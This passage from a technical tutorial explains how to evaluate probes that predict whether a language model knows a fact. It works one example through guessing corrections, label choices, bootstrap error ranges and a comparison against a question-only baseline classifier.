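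Kazei compared probes on small models with classifiers that used the words of the question, its subject area and its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier, and 2.5 points less accurately on the obscure questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was 21–25 points more accurate than the best classifier on two public sets of trivia questions. Difficulty therefore explains most of a probe's success in some models and much less in others, so an evaluator has to run the comparison for each model.

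### A worked example from raw questions to a reported score

The evaluator starts with 1,000 four-option questions about obscure subjects, balances the answer key, and leaves out any question flagged by the screening with hidden questions or invented subjects. The reader's training data must not include the same subjects. Kirin reports that an earlier study gave inflated results because items built from the same source appeared in both the training and the test data. The evaluator fixes the labeling rules, the layer and the wording of the question to the reader before looking at the reader's scores.

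The model answers every question with and without the options, as in the previous section. The reader then gives a verdict on each question:

| Model's result | Questions | Reader reports "known" |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 352 | 308 |
| Right only with the options | 198 | 64 |
| Wrong in both formats | 450 | 90 |

With the loose labels, the reader's sensitivity is (308 + 64)/550, or 68%, and its specificity is 360/450, or 80%. The AUROC is the average of the two, 0.74.

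To correct this for guessing, the evaluator needs the guess rate. The model answers 300 questions in which invented subjects replace the real ones, and it picks the originally correct option on 75 of them, a guess rate of 25%. It should therefore make one lucky hit for every three wrong answers. That gives 150 lucky hits for the 450 wrong answers, including 30 that the reader classified as "known", since it classified 90 of the wrong answers that way. Subtracting the lucky hits leaves 372 − 30 = 342 reports of "known" for 550 − 150 = 400 known facts. The corrected sensitivity is 86% and the AUROC is 0.83. Putting λ = 27% into the earlier equation gives the same result.

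The strict labels cover the 352 questions that the model got right in both formats and the 450 that it got wrong in both, and they give an AUROC of 0.84. Without options, the model gave the real subject's answer for 6 of the 300 invented subjects, or 2%. It should therefore have guessed right in both formats on about 12 of the 600 questions whose answers it doesn't know, so λ is 12/352 and the corrected AUROC is 0.85. The evaluator also retests 100 of the questions labeled "not known" in other wordings and finds no missed facts. The true rate of missed facts is therefore probably below 3%, and a rate of 3% would raise the corrected AUROC only to 0.86.

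About 340 of the roughly 400 known facts are in the strict set, so the 198 undecided questions should include about 60. If the reader did as well on these questions as on the strict set, it would label about 82 of them "known", but it labeled only 64 that way. The reader probably misses more of the facts that the model recognizes in a list but doesn't write unaided, which is why the strict score is slightly too high.

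For the error range, the evaluator uses a bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and repeats the whole calculation, including the number of lucky hits. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results give the range:

| Labels | AUROC | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Loose, uncorrected | 0.74 | 0.71–0.77 |
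| Loose, corrected for guessing | 0.83 | 0.79–0.87 |
| Strict, corrected for guessing | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 |

If several questions concern the same subject, the program should draw whole subjects rather than individual questions, because the answers within a subject aren't independent. Torrielli and colleagues had 6,000 answers per oracle but only 20 secret words, so they also checked their ranking of methods by redrawing the words.

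These ranges assume a guess rate of exactly 25%. That rate is an estimate from 75 successes in 300 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 30%, which would put the corrected score for the loose labels between 0.80 and 0.87. Adding invented subjects would reduce this uncertainty, but adding test questions would not.

Finally, the evaluator trains a simple classifier on the wording of other questions and grades it in the same way. Suppose it scores an AUROC of 0.62 with the loose labels, or 0.67 after correction. The evaluator would report that the reader has an AUROC of 0.83, with a sampling range of 0.79–0.87 and a range of 0.80–0.87 from the guess rate, and that this is 0.16 higher than a classifier that sees only the question. The evaluator would also report the strict score of 0.85 and the 64 "known" verdicts on the 198 undecided questions.
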